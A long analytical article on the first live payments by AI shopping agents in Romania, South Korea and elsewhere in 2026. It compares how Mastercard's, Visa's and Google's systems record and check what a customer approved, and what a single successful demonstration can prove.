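Dana Dima, BCR's executive vice-president for retail and private banking, called purchases by AI agents an important development in how customers will use digital services. Dima said that transactions must remain secure, transparent and under the customer's control as they become more autonomous, and that BCR was glad to open a new stage of "intelligent payment solutions" in Romania. Dima did not mention customer demand, and BCR gave no date for offering the service to customers.

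These statements are weak evidence of BCR's own thinking, because other banks used nearly the same words. Nordea's head of transaction banking, Kirsi Wiitala, called agentic commerce "an important evolution in how customers will interact with digital services" and then said, like Dima, what is essential as transactions become more autonomous. Mastercard's managers in Romania, Hungary and northern Europe all said that AI can simplify everyday tasks or shopping but that trust and security must come first. Mastercard probably supplied a common text that each bank adapted. BCR's motive may simply have been to check that its cards would work if customers started using agents, and to be the first bank in the country to announce that they did.

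Some Romanian coverage went beyond the press release. The Bizz called the payment a test in its headline and ended cautiously, saying that how quickly the technology spread would depend on regulation, consumer trust, clear responsibility for errors, and merchants' ability to fit agent payments into their existing systems. The BCR purchase left most of these questions open because it involved one customer, who had presumably agreed to take part, and a shop owned by Mastercard. The companies reported no error, so the purchase did not show who would pay for one.

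Six months later, Romanian coverage still described agents that spend without asking each time as a future development. On 31 October, two Worldline employees, Alex Jilavu and David Dunică, explained agent payments at a technology event in Bucharest and said that agents would need virtual cards and spending limits, according to Capital's *Inteligența artificială va putea face rezervări și cheltui bani în locul tău* ("Artificial intelligence will be able to make bookings and spend money in your place"). A virtual card is a separate card number that the customer can restrict or cancel without affecting the main card. Together with a spending limit, it caps the loss if an agent makes a mistake. BCR's safeguard instead relied on the customer being there to confirm the payment.

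The financial daily Bursa headlined its November report with banks' fear of letting AI spend customers' money "on its own". BCR's payment does little to ease that fear, because the customer almost certainly approved the purchase with a passkey.

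## South Korea: an airport ride and Shinhan Card's test

In South Korea, an agent bought a car ride from Incheon International Airport to a hotel in Gwanghwamun, in central Seoul. The seller was hoppa, an independent company that sells taxi and limousine transfers in many countries, whereas BCR's agent bought from a shop that Mastercard owns. CardInfoLink, a payment technology company, supplied the agent and connected it to hoppa's platform. According to Mastercard, the agent searched the available options, booked a car and paid for it through Agent Pay.

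Mastercard announced the payment on 17 March 2026. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, reported that it took place earlier that month and that the agent used the customer's location to find the best route. On 30 March, Shinhan Card announced its own test with Mastercard, in which an agent also found, booked and paid for transport through a "global mobility service". Shinhan did not name the service or the company behind the agent, or disclose the route, fare or date.

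### Two claims to be first

Mastercard claimed South Korea's "first live, authenticated agentic transaction", which covers cards from any issuer. In Singapore and Hong Kong, it claimed only its own first such payment, so a competitor could have made one earlier. Shinhan's claim covers only Korean card companies, so it and Mastercard's claim about South Korea can both be true, whether they describe one payment or two.

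Neither Mastercard nor Shinhan Card has said whether the ride from Incheon airport was Shinhan's test. Mastercard did not name the issuer of the card that paid for the ride, and DigitalToday's report doesn't either. Later Korean coverage of Shinhan, such as 비즈한국's *'AI Agent Pay' Is Coming*, dates its test to March but doesn't connect it with hoppa or the airport.

The card used for the Incheon ride was probably either Shinhan's or a foreign one. If another Korean company had issued it, Shinhan could hardly have called itself the first, unless that company had played no active part. A foreign card is plausible because a ride from the airport to a hotel is something a visitor would buy.

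The two announcements describe the same kind of purchase in the same month, and both involve Mastercard, so they may well refer to the same payment. But on 17 March Mastercard still described work with Korean card issuers as a plan, which suggests that Shinhan's test was separate. Mastercard's headline also refers to "transactions", although the text describes only one. The public record therefore establishes only that at least one live agent payment took place in South Korea in March 2026.

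### What Shinhan designed and what the customer approved

According to Asia Business Daily, Shinhan and Mastercard jointly designed authentication and management of the agent's authority, the payment process, improvements to the AI's functions, and merchant connections. Shinhan's role was larger than the one BCR described for itself in Romania. Managing authority means deciding what an agent may do for a customer and checking that it stays within those limits. Shinhan didn't disclose what limits it set or how it enforced them. Agent Pay already had tokens and passkeys, so much of Shinhan's work was probably fitting these to its own systems.

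The customer could complete the purchase with "just a single authorization", but Shinhan didn't say when the customer would give it. If the agent found a car to Gwanghwamun for 90,000 won (roughly 50 to 60 euros), the customer might confirm that car and fare at purchase, or might have given permission at the start, before the agent chose a car.

The customer more likely approved the order at purchase than set limits in advance. In its announcements from Malaysia, Hong Kong and Thailand, Mastercard said that payment passkeys secure the "purchase confirmation", which implies that the customer confirms an actual order. But in its Korean announcement, Mastercard doesn't mention passkeys or Agentic Tokens and describes the payment only as authenticated. Shinhan said its test had preserved "security" and "control", but a customer could also have some control by setting limits in advance.

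In either case, the agent made most of the choices. Shinhan said the agent found the "optimal" means of transport but didn't say whether that meant the cheapest, the fastest or the one with the most room for luggage. A customer who sees only the agent's choice can reject it but can't easily tell whether there was a better one.

### How controlled the test was

Asia Business Daily reported that Shinhan's test took place in real merchant transactions "rather than in a simulated or controlled environment". Jae-Youl Yang, who runs digital payments at Mastercard Korea, likewise said the Incheon payment showed agents working in a "real-world commercial environment".

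Mastercard (2026) described a nearly identical purchase in Malaysia quite differently, saying it took place in a "controlled pilot environment". It announced on 4 March that CardInfoLink's agent had booked a hoppa ride from Kuala Lumpur's airport to KL Sentral, the city's main railway station. A photograph with the announcement shows Tim Murphy, Mastercard's vice chair, using the agent.

Shinhan's test was live, meaning that a real card paid a real merchant with real money, and this is probably the distinction the newspaper had in mind. It was almost certainly also controlled, meaning that the organisers chose the customer, the agent, the merchant and the moment, since Shinhan and Mastercard had designed the payment process and the merchant connection themselves. Shinhan also called it a test and didn't say that ordinary cardholders could take part.

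In these announcements, "launch" may also not mean commercial deployment. When Mastercard announced the Incheon payment, it listed Malaysia among the countries where Agent Pay had already launched successfully. Less than two weeks earlier, it had called the Malaysian payments a pilot and said that commercial deployment would follow in phases.

### The same ride across Asia

Mastercard had already made agent payments in Australia, New Zealand and India. It then used agents to buy similar airport rides in markets across East and South-East Asia over about five weeks.

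| Place | Announced (2026) | Ride | Transport company | Issuers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 4 March | Kuala Lumpur airport to KL Sentral | hoppa | CIMB, RHB |
| Singapore | 4 March | To Changi Airport | hoppa | DBS, UOB |
| South Korea (Mastercard) | 17 March | Incheon airport to a Gwanghwamun hotel | hoppa | None |
| Hong Kong | 27 March | To Hong Kong's airport | hoppa | HSBC, DBS and four others |
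| South Korea (Shinhan) | 30 March | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Shinhan Card |
| Thailand | 7 April | Suvarnabhumi airport to Central Chidlom, Bangkok | Elife | KTC |

In Singapore, Mastercard worked with the banks DBS and UOB (Mastercard, 2026), and Fintech News Singapore reported that CardInfoLink again supplied the agent. As with the European purchases on Priceless.com, Mastercard could keep the same agent and merchant and change only the cards.

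Mastercard (2026) went furthest in Hong Kong, where it named HSBC and DBS as its partners for the airport ride. It said that similar payments had worked with every type of Mastercard card that Hong Kong banks issue, including cards from Citi, Hang Seng, Standard Chartered and Mox. This is fairly good evidence that adding another issuer takes little work once the agent and the merchant are connected. It also makes it more noticeable that the Korean announcement does not name an issuer, because Mastercard named the banks in all the other places.

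In Thailand, Mastercard (2026) also used a different merchant, so the method doesn't depend on hoppa. The agent booked through Elife, a competitor of hoppa, and paid with a card from Krungthai Card (KTC), in what Mastercard again called a controlled pilot environment. Sayan Datta, Elife's vice-president of sales, described the project as the company's first strategic step into financial technology.

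Airport rides are an easy purchase for an agent. The customer only has to specify a pick-up point, destination, time and number of passengers, and the company can quote the fare before the trip. There is no size or colour to get wrong and nothing to return. If the agent picks the wrong terminal, the customer has a good chance of noticing before confirming.

The agent also connected directly to the seller. Mastercard said that CardInfoLink's agent in Malaysia and Hong Kong connects to hoppa's network of taxis and airport limousines, and it described the Korean set-up in similar terms. So the rides probably didn't test an ordinary checkout, and perhaps BCR's purchase didn't either. Mastercard also didn't say that the agent compared hoppa's price with a local taxi app or the airport train, so the agent may have chosen only among hoppa's cars.

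The rides are still better evidence of merchant acceptance than BCR's purchase, because companies outside Mastercard took the bookings and the money. But hoppa and Elife had agreed to take part and connected their systems in advance, so the payments don't show what would happen if an agent tried to buy something from a Korean shop that had not prepared for it.

### Shinhan's plans for payment in a chat window

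After the March test, Shinhan said it would introduce agent payments for travel and shopping first and then extend them. In April it joined the Agentic AI Alliance, a state-led body of about 250 companies and institutions that aims to develop the country's AI agent industry. 비즈한국 reported that Shinhan was the only private financial company in it. Shinhan works in the division that promotes the use of agents and drafts guidelines for responsible use, so it can influence the rules before they are settled. In June, *US exchanges use AI to trade digital assets* (Kyoung, 2026) described South Korea as held back by uncertainty over regulation and liability.

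On 10 September, Shinhan and another card company, Hana Card, announced a more concrete plan to work with SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, on a standard for payments by AI agents. The work is part of AI for All, a government programme to give everyone in South Korea free access to services built on Korean AI models. The science ministry had chosen three groups of companies to build these services, led by SK Telecom, KT (another telecoms company) and Kakao, which runs the messaging app KakaoTalk.

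Financial News' *From Chatting with AI to Payment* (2026) describes a planned service in which an AI agent would suggest options and the customer would pay in SK Telecom's chat window. At present, customers have to go to the shop's site or an outside payment page to buy what an AI agent recommends. The companies want the service to cover shopping, travel, leisure and utility bills, with fewer search and authentication steps. They also hope that older people who struggle with apps will find it easier to pay by conversation.

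The card companies plan to look for fraudulent payments in real time, including those caused by an AI malfunction or a hacked chatbot, and to offer compensation for an agent's mistaken purchases. They did not explain how the customer would confirm an order. This omission matters more here than in the airport test, because "fewer authentication steps" could mean a single fingerprint for each purchase or no confirmation for small ones.

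Shinhan and Hana's planned service, which they call "Agent Pay", may not run on Mastercard Agent Pay. Financial News uses the name for any service in which an agent handles a purchase from recommendation to payment, and its report doesn't mention Mastercard. Shinhan can presumably reuse some of its design from the March test, but the companies have not said whether the service would use a card network's tokens or, if so, which network's.

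### A December launch that moved to 2027

The payment service had not launched by 5 December 2026. In September, Shinhan and Hana were aiming for an official launch in December. By 25 October, the card companies planned to release it in 2027, and hoped to do so in the first half of the year, according to *카드사 '에이전트 커머스' 시대 연다…내년 에이전트 페이 출시* ("Card companies open the era of agent commerce") (김, 2026). The plan also covers BC Card, a member of KT's group.

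SK Telecom's plans for December were more modest. Its head of AI business, Kim Ji-hoon, gave an interview on 14 September that appeared in 서 (2026), *SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부"* ("AI phones for you to book hospitals and taxis"). Kim said three things had to be ready by the end of the year: a chatbot, an assistant for public services and a few functions that let an agent carry out tasks. He did not list card payment among those functions. A prototype could phone a clinic to ask how many patients were waiting. Kim also said the share of tasks an agent completes matters more than the number of monthly users.

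The science ministry has set the launch of all three groups' AI for All services for 15 December, and the groups were completing their final reviews at the start of the month, according to Telecompaper's *Korea to launch govt-backed AI for All services on 15 December*. But this is not the launch of Shinhan's payment service. In late November, 최 and 윤 (2026), in *전화·포털·카톡 'AI비서' 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* ("Three companies compete with AI assistants"), reported that the services would start mainly as general chatbots and add specialised agents from 2027 because of growing concern about the side effects of agents. They also named privacy and safety as major problems to solve as AI takes on bookings and payments.

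SK Telecom will offer its service, A.ll, as a new version of an assistant that already has more than 10 million monthly users. It will focus on making phone calls for people, according to *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (Nam, 2026). Its competitor Pickle, an app from a Korean-founded start-up in Silicon Valley, already arranges transport and restaurant bookings. Pickle passed 400,000 monthly users within about six weeks of its launch in October. Some service providers have restricted such agents because of concerns about accountability, identity checks and personal data. Shinhan and SK Telecom may therefore have to win over merchants one at a time, even if their payment technology works.

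Other Korean card companies have not moved much faster. In November, BC Card was still developing an agent payment service with an AI start-up, according to 이 (2026), *쇼핑도 송금도 AI가 척척···카드사, '에이전트 결제' 판 키운다* ("Card companies expand agent payments"). Hyundai Card had tested AI with JPMorgan, but to manage companies' cash and foreign exchange rather than for shopping.

### The Bank of Korea's deposit tokens

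South Korea's central bank has tested deposit tokens, which are digital tokens that represent money in a bank account, as a way for agents to pay without a card. The Bank of Korea confirmed that the tokens could be used to pay for goods in a service where AI searches for products and buys them, according to Asia Business Daily's *"AI Unlocks Your Wallet"... Payment Market Reshaped by 'Agentic Commerce'*. The April 2026 article doesn't identify the goods or say whether a customer approved each purchase.

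The main attraction of digital tokens is that payments can settle immediately. The Bank of Korea's digital currency programme, Project Hangang, includes plans for a system that uses smart contracts, programs that carry out a transaction when certain conditions are met. In principle, a smart contract could release money for a car ride only if the fare was below the customer's limit. It would still need reliable information about the order and, like any spending limit, it wouldn't stop payment for a ride to the wrong hotel if the fare was low enough.

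The bank also wants agents to be able to pay for digital assets with digital currency and deposit tokens. Card companies may combine the two approaches. KB Kookmin Card, for example, is working on a system that connects digital assets on public blockchains to ordinary card payments.

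## How these payments compare with others

BCR's agent bought an experience from a shop that Mastercard owns, and the company behind the Korean airport ride had connected its systems to the agent in advance. Other agent payments in 2026 provide some of what is missing from these two. In Australia the companies named the AI model, in the Netherlands they described how the customer approved the order, and in Romania another bank's agent bought from a toy shop over the Visa network.

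### Cinema tickets and a ski trip in Australia

On 28 January 2026, Mastercard announced Australia's first authenticated agent payments. One agent bought tickets from the Event Cinemas chain with a Commonwealth Bank debit card. Another booked accommodation in Thredbo, a ski resort in New South Wales, with a Westpac credit card. IPSI, an Australian payment company, processed both payments, and both agents used Matilda, a large language model from the Melbourne firm Maincode.

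BCR and Shinhan didn't name the model behind their agents. The agents in Australia used Matilda, which shows that Agent Pay can work with a small local firm's model as well as with software from Microsoft or OpenAI. There is little evidence of how well Matilda shops, because Mastercard didn't publish the customers' instructions or the options the agents considered. In *Australia's first fully authorised agentic payment*, the Business Council of Australia wrote that the agent picked the best option for the customer's preferences and budget. If so, it had more to decide than an agent told to buy one particular ticket.

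Mastercard said the cardholder in the Australian payment had consented, but didn't say whether they saw the final order. An EU rule makes it likely that BCR's cardholder approved the payment at the time of purchase, but that rule doesn't apply in Australia.

Event Cinemas has no ownership tie to Mastercard. Its parent company, EVT, also owns the Thredbo resort, so EVT may well have sold the accommodation too, although Mastercard didn't name the seller. The Paypers reported a repeat in New Zealand, again with IPSI and Matilda, in which agents bought tickets from Event Cinemas and a stay at a QT hotel in Queenstown. QT is another EVT brand, so all four purchases probably depended on EVT's willingness to take part.

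Other sellers were less welcoming. The technology magazine Information Age reported that from 20 February eBay would bar "buy-for-me agents" and any automated process that tried to place orders without human review. Amazon had already blocked some AI companies from collecting its product data.

The partners also described the Australian results differently. Monica Wegner of Commonwealth Bank called them "early, controlled trials". Mastercard's Surin Fernando said the company had shown it "could do it at scale", according to Capital Brief's *AI bots buy movie tickets and book Thredbo stays in Mastercard trial*. Wegner's description is much more accurate, because there were only two purchases.

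### A shop's own agent in the Netherlands

ING, Worldline and Mastercard (2026) announced their payment on 2 June. An ING cardholder was looking online for a wedding anniversary gift. A Dutch merchant's AI agent found concert tickets within the customer's budget, presented a selection, and completed the purchase only after the customer explicitly approved it. ING authenticated the customer and authorised the payment, and Worldline processed it for both the bank and the merchant. The companies didn't disclose the merchant, the AI model or the price.

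Of the payments discussed here, this is the clearest example of a customer giving approval at the time of purchase. The customer also saw several options, whereas Shinhan's customer may have seen only the agent's choice.

Because the agent belonged to the seller, it didn't have to get past the shop's bot filters and couldn't end up on a fake site. Its operator also had no incentive to let it mention that another site sold the same tickets for less. The payment therefore shows that a European bank and processor could handle a purchase labelled as an agent's, but it shows very little about whether a customer's agent could shop around.

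Van de Walle emphasized that every element of the transaction flow was in Europe. The bank, the merchant and the processing were, but Mastercard is American, and the companies didn't say where the AI model ran. They also said the payment proved that the method works across several European markets. The customer and merchant were both Dutch, so that claim depends on Worldline using the same infrastructure in Belgium.

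The companies called the Romanian payment Europe's first end-to-end agent payment "in production". Three months earlier, Santander and Mastercard had announced Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent, which also ran through Santander's live systems. Mastercard joined in both claims, and it is unclear how "live" differs from "in production".

On 2 July, ING and Worldline (2026) announced another payment, made in Germany with Visa. The customer first set conditions, including what to buy and when, and a merchant's agent found a product. The customer then confirmed with a passkey and ING authorised the payment. Hans Overeem, ING's head of payments in the Netherlands, mentioned "delayed capture", where the shop collects the money some time after the bank has approved the payment. That would suit an order that has to wait for a certain date. The German payment came closer than the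 Dutch one to relying on limits set in advance, but the customer still had to confirm it. Worldline described the customer as authenticating the "purchase intent", so it is not entirely clear whether the customer approved the particular product or only the conditions.

### A Lego store in Romania

Banca Transilvania joined Agentic Ready, Visa's programme for testing agent payments, before BCR announced its purchase. It announced its membership on 17 March in *BT, the first bank in Romania to join the Visa Agentic Ready* (2026). On 2 July, Banca Transilvania announced that an agent had bought something for a customer at Brick Depot, a Lego store, using a real card and the shop's existing payment systems. The customer used a Visa passkey. The bank didn't disclose the product, the price, the customer's instruction, the AI model or the company that ran the agent, so outsiders know no more about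 this agent's decisions than about those of BCR's agent.

The merchant is the main improvement. Visa (2026) named Brick Depot alongside the travel site lastminute.com, the retailer Frasers and the software seller Cleverbridge, and presented their sales as an advance on tests at "controlled storefronts". Visa didn't mention Mastercard, but the phrase describes Priceless.com well. Brick Depot was independent of Visa, but it had agreed to take part, and Banca Transilvania calls it a "merchant partner" of the bank.

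Visa listed 31 issuers that had completed such purchases. Five of them, including the Polish bank mBank and the Swiss card company Viseca, were also on van de Walle's list for Mastercard, so some issuers are trying both systems. Visa's list includes BCR's Czech sister bank, Česká spořitelna, but not BCR.

BCR and Mastercard can still claim Romania's first agent payment, because they announced theirs in April and Banca Transilvania claimed only its own first. But their claim is now limited to the first announced agent payment by a Romanian bank's customer, which was made on an international website that Mastercard runs. Banca Transilvania's payment was the first announced purchase by an agent from a separate retailer in Romania.

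The word "authenticated" in BCR's claim also matters, because people in Romania could already have been shopping through uncertified agents.

### How Visa's system differs from Agent Pay

Banca Transilvania's payment ran on Visa Intelligent Commerce, which has much in common with Agent Pay. Operators register their agents, each agent gets its own tokens, customers confirm with passkeys, and agents can pay through an ordinary checkout form. Shops recognise agents through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on Web Bot Auth, and through a directory of agents. In an example on a Visa developer page, a customer picks a pair of shoes, confirms with a passkey and lets the agent pay.

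The clearest difference in the published designs is who checks the payment against the customer's instruction. Visa describes two comparisons:

1. When the agent requests payment credentials for a specific merchant and amount, Visa compares the request with the instruction that the customer authenticated.
2. When the shop's payment request reaches the network, Visa compares it with the agent's request for credentials.

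If Julie approved 100 euros and the shop tried to charge 120, the second comparison should reveal the mismatch. It can't catch a wrong shoe size, because it covers only the merchant and the amount. Visa's approach requires less work from merchants than Agent Pay's third level of integration, where the shop checks against the customer's instruction.

Visa also notes that the merchant identifier in the agent's data may not match the one the acquirer sends, so the network needs a way to link them. Visa describes the product as still in development. The two systems may differ less in practice, since Mastercard can also restrict a token to one merchant.

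With the customer's consent, Visa also gives agents information based on the customer's past purchases to improve their suggestions. Fourez listed no such service in the Agent Pay framework, which instead helps merchants recognise returning customers.

In its newer documentation, Visa distinguishes companies that connect their own agent from "agent enablers", which connect agents for several other companies. Visa checks an agent's signature when the agent requests payment credentials, so an impostor accepted by a shop that didn't check carefully should still be unable to get them.

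### The payments side by side

| Payment | Announced (2026) | Merchant | Independent of the network? | Who ran the agent | How the customer approved | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank and Westpac, Australia | 28 January | Event Cinemas; unnamed seller of Thredbo accommodation | Yes for the cinema; probably for the accommodation | Not stated; Maincode supplied the model | Consent, timing not stated | Prices, instructions |
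| Mastercard, South Korea | 17 March | hoppa | Yes | CardInfoLink | Not stated | Issuer, fare, AI model |
| Shinhan Card, South Korea | 30 March | Unnamed transport service | Presumably | Not stated | One authorisation, timing not stated | Route, fare, AI model |
| BCR, Romania | April | Priceless.com | No, Mastercard owns it | Not stated; payOS managed the process | Passkey, almost certainly at purchase | Experience, price, instruction, AI model |
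| ING and Worldline, Netherlands | 2 June | Unnamed seller of concert tickets | Presumably | The merchant | Explicit approval at purchase | Price, AI model |
| Banca Transilvania, Romania | 2 July | Brick Depot | Yes, but a partner of the bank | Not stated | Passkey, probably at purchase | Product, price, instruction, AI model |

The disclosed result is the same in every row: the payment went through.

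### What a single success can establish

One completed payment proves that the systems connect. The network accepted the token, the issuer approved the request and the merchant took the order. The payment would have failed if any of these steps had, so even a staged purchase is a fair test of the connections.

A single successful payment provides almost no evidence about how often such payments fail. An agent that fails half the time still has an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. By a rough statistical rule, after *n* successes and no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For the 36 institutions on van de Walle's list, that would be about 8%. But the rule requires independent attempts and a complete count of failures. Those institutions all used the same shop and technical partner, and the list covers only successes.

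Fraud is much harder to measure because it is rarer. A network would need about 15,000 agent payments without a single fraud to show, with the same confidence, that fraud affects fewer than one in 5,000. This would still be weak evidence if all the participants were volunteers and criminals were not yet targeting these payments. One purchase also cannot show how the systems would behave when handling many payments.

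The companies in the German payment accepted part of this. In an interview with Macovei (2026), *Europe's live agentic payment*, they said that growth would need compelling uses, common standards, systems that work across Europe and compliance with European rules. They did not present one transaction as proof that mass adoption was imminent.

No participant in the payments in the table appears to have published an error or fraud rate for live agent payments. In December 2025, Visa said that it and its partners had completed "hundreds" of them, but it didn't give the number of attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated. There may be better figures that haven't been published. More than 40 European banks now use Visa's Agentic Ready programme, and Visa plans to develop it using findings from its tests with merchants and processors, according to medianet's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm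 auf Händler, Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026).

Visa has published error rates for simulated shopping. In a benchmark that Visa (2026) released on 5 November, 22 AI models each tried 15 shopping tasks three times, for 990 runs in total. In one task, a customer wants a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended, but doesn't volunteer the budget or the video formats it must support. To pass, the model must uncover every requirement through conversation and then make the right decision, which may be to buy nothing. Roberts (2026) reported in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that another AI agent played the customer.

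The models failed 42.8% of the runs. They bought something in 54% of those failures, so about 23% of all runs ended in a purchase that was wrong or that the model didn't have enough information to justify. The best models, versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, passed 82% of their runs, and the worst passed 29%.

The consistency results are the most relevant to demonstrations. Models passed 57.2% of attempts overall, but they passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. So when a model passed one attempt, it had only about a 60% chance of also passing the other two. A company that demonstrated one of those successes would have made the model look more reliable than it was.

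These figures aren't error rates for Agent Pay or Visa Intelligent Commerce. The tasks were deliberately vague, and a real customer who had to approve the order could have refused the wrong television. The benchmark also doesn't yet cover checkout or payment, although Visa plans to add both. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, told Roberts, "We're not there yet from a trust or technology perspective."

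## What the system proves about the customer's wishes

When an issuer receives an Agent Pay payment, the token shows whose card it is and which certified agent is using it. A passkey shows at most that the customer approved one shop and one amount. The issuer would see the same evidence if the agent had ordered toddler shoes by mistake. Agents often made such mistakes in Visa's benchmark of simulated shopping.

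Mastercard designed Verifiable Intent to close part of this gap. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced it on 5 March 2026 as an open specification developed with Google. It defines a tamper-resistant record of what a customer authorised an agent to do. Shops, issuers and customers can check this record.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the overview in the specification's public code repository, states that no party to a purchase can verify that an agent did what the user wanted. The solution it offers addresses only part of this problem. The record provides evidence that the agent stayed "within the scope delegated by a human user", but an agent can stay within that scope and still buy the wrong thing.

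### Three linked signatures

The record is a chain of signed statements, called layers. The first comes from a credential provider, typically the bank that issued the card. This layer identifies the customer and contains a public key whose matching private key is on the customer's device. The customer signs the second layer with that private key. If the agent will buy without asking again, the second layer contains the agent's public key, and the agent signs a third layer when it places the order.

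| Layer | Who signs | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | Customer's identity, last four digits of the card, customer's public key | About a year |
| 2, approval at purchase | Customer's device | Final order and payment details | About 15 minutes |
| 2, limits set in advance | Customer's device | Limits on the order and the payment, agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
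| 3, only with limits set in advance | Agent | Payment details for the network, order for the shop | About 5 minutes |

Anyone checking the chain first verifies the credential provider's signature, then uses the customer's public key from that layer to check the customer's signature. The customer's layer contains the key for checking the agent's signature. An impostor can't complete the chain because the customer never signed the impostor's key. If someone changes a limit of 300 dollars to 3,000, the customer's signature no longer matches.

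The second layer has two versions, which Mastercard calls "Immediate" (approval at purchase) and "Autonomous" (limits set in advance). In Mastercard's example of an Immediate purchase, a customer buying three tennis balls for $5.99 reviews and signs the final order, and the agent only passes it on. This is fairly strong evidence of the customer's wishes, because the signature covers the actual goods and price. But the signature doesn't show that the customer read the order carefully, or that what the agent told them about it was true.

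When limits are set in advance, the customer signs before there is an order. The signature proves only that the customer accepted the limits, and for up to 30 days the agent can choose anything within those limits.

The agent's layer has two parts so that each company sees only what it needs. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) says that the payment network receives the final payment values and the merchant receives the final checkout details. Both parts contain the same hash of the order, so the network can match the payment to the order without seeing the order's contents. According to the FIDO Alliance, no single participant sees the full record.

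This protects privacy, but it also prevents the network from checking the goods during the payment. Only the shop can compare the order with what the customer wanted, and the shop profits from the sale. An honest shop has good reason to check because a wrong order may be returned, but a dishonest shop doesn't. The signed record could still count against a dishonest shop in a later dispute.

### A racket and some balls for under 300 dollars

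Mastercard's example of limits set in advance is the instruction "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Suppose the customer signs a permission with those limits and puts the phone away. The agent finds a racket for $255 and balls for $25, and the shop prepares an order for $280. The network checks that the total is under $300 and that the money is going to Tennis Warehouse. The shop checks that it is the merchant the customer allowed, and the order passes.

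If a beginner asks for a light racket with a small grip and the agent picks a heavy one with a large grip at the same price, the order still passes. Mastercard's overview divides the customer's wishes into those that software can enforce (amount, payee and merchant) and descriptive details such as product name, brand, colour and size. These details provide "informational context" for anyone who looks at the record later, but a mismatch in them doesn't stop the payment.

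| Order | Total | Result of checking the amount and the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| The right racket and balls from Tennis Warehouse | $280 | Passes |
| The same goods from another shop | $280 | Fails, wrong merchant |
| The right racket with more expensive balls | $310 | Fails, over the limit |
| A racket of the wrong brand or size from Tennis Warehouse | $280 | Passes |
| The right goods, which Tennis Warehouse usually sells for $200 | $280 | Passes |

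A customer can make the permission stricter by listing acceptable products. Mastercard's overview includes "allowed line items" among the limits a customer can sign, but not among those it describes as machine-enforceable. So if the customer had named a particular racket, the fourth order in the table might fail, depending on how the software compares the items. Google has specified that comparison in more detail.

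The specification was also still a draft, version 0.1, on 20 April 2026, and the number of limit types was unclear. An example program in the repository is meant to demonstrate "all 5" of them. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), a proposal for extending the specification, lists seven: allowed merchants, line items, payees, amount ranges, budgets, recurrence, and a reference that ties the payment to its order. *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer* (Pico, 2026) gives the total as eight but names only some of them. The example program may be out of date, and Pico may be counting two kinds of recurrence separately.

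Borthwick and Msebenzi point out that all these limits describe only the purchase, not conditions in the outside world. An agent might have valid permission to buy shares on an exchange that has suspended trading. In the tennis example, the customer might want the racket only if the weekend's tournament goes ahead. They propose a new family of limits that would depend on a signed statement from an outside source. The document is an individual proposal with no official standing, and its six-month term ended on 12 November 2026.

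### How Google's protocol matches products

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for purchases by AI agents, on 16 September 2025. Fourez describes Verifiable Intent as aligned with AP2. In both, the customer signs either a final order or a set of limits. Both also use one signed statement for the goods and another for the payment, linked by a hash. AP2 also sets out what the agent, the shop and the payment companies must each do, whereas Verifiable Intent mainly covers the format of the signed record. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, whose working groups are continuing to standardise it.

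Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a customer's permission can contain one or more lines, each with a quantity and a list of acceptable product codes. For example, a permission for one racket, either R1 or R2, and two tubes of balls, B1, calls for three items in total.

- An order for one R1 and two B1 passes, because all three items match.
- An order for a different racket and two B1 fails, because only two items match.
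- An order for one R1, two B1 and a sports bag also fails, because it contains four items and only three match.

The number of matches must equal both the number of items the customer wanted and the number in the order, so the rule catches extra items as well as substitutions. It would also catch the wrong racket, provided the customer had listed the acceptable ones.

That condition is serious because a customer who knows the exact product codes has already done most of the shopping. Someone who wants a good beginner's racket would leave the agent to draw up the list, and the agent may get it wrong. AP2 requires the agent to state its interpretation of what the customer wants. The customer then approves the permission on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software rather than an AI model. These steps give the customer a chance to notice a mistake.

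The customer will probably check the product's title, but the rule compares only its code. If the agent attached the heavy racket's code to the light racket's name, the customer could approve the right name and the software would accept the wrong racket.

Some wishes don't fit any of AP2's limits. The documentation gives the example of a customer who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than 1,000 dollars. The price is easy to enforce, but none of the ten types of limit currently documented covers distance from a stage. The agent could list the acceptable seats in advance if it knew which would go on sale. Otherwise, a shop that isn't sure it can meet the request may require the customer to come back and confirm.

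AP2's *Agent Authorization* also requires software to treat any limit it doesn't recognise as a failed check. The shop can then ask the customer to approve the final order directly. This is safer than ignoring the limit, but each new type of limit will cause refusals until enough shops support it.

Repeat purchases are harder to control. A $300 limit applies to each payment separately, so an agent could place two $280 orders without breaking it. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse a permission unless the earlier attempt was rejected, and payment companies may refuse overlapping orders but don't have to. A separate budget limit covers the total of several payments, but someone has to track what the agent has already spent.

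AP2 also allows the agent's operator to sign on the customer's behalf, after getting the customer's consent on the operator's own trusted surface. Shops then don't need a credential from the customer's bank, but they have to trust that the operator got this consent. In Verifiable Intent the customer's own device signs, which is better evidence of what the customer agreed to.

### What the Romanian and Korean customers may have approved

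BCR and Mastercard didn't mention Verifiable Intent when they announced the Romanian payment. Nothing Mastercard or Shinhan Card disclosed about the South Korean payments suggests it was used there either. Its use in South Korea is unlikely because Fourez wrote on 5 March that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay "in the coming months", and Mastercard announced the ride from Incheon airport only 12 days later. BCR's purchase came in April, when the specification was still a first draft.

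The passkey in the Romanian payment suggests, but doesn't prove, that the customer approved the purchase when it was made. If so, the records at Mastercard or BCR should show that the customer accepted a purchase from Priceless.com at a certain price, but not necessarily what the customer had asked for. Someone who wanted a dinner for two and settled for a wine tasting would leave the same evidence as someone who had wanted the tasting all along.

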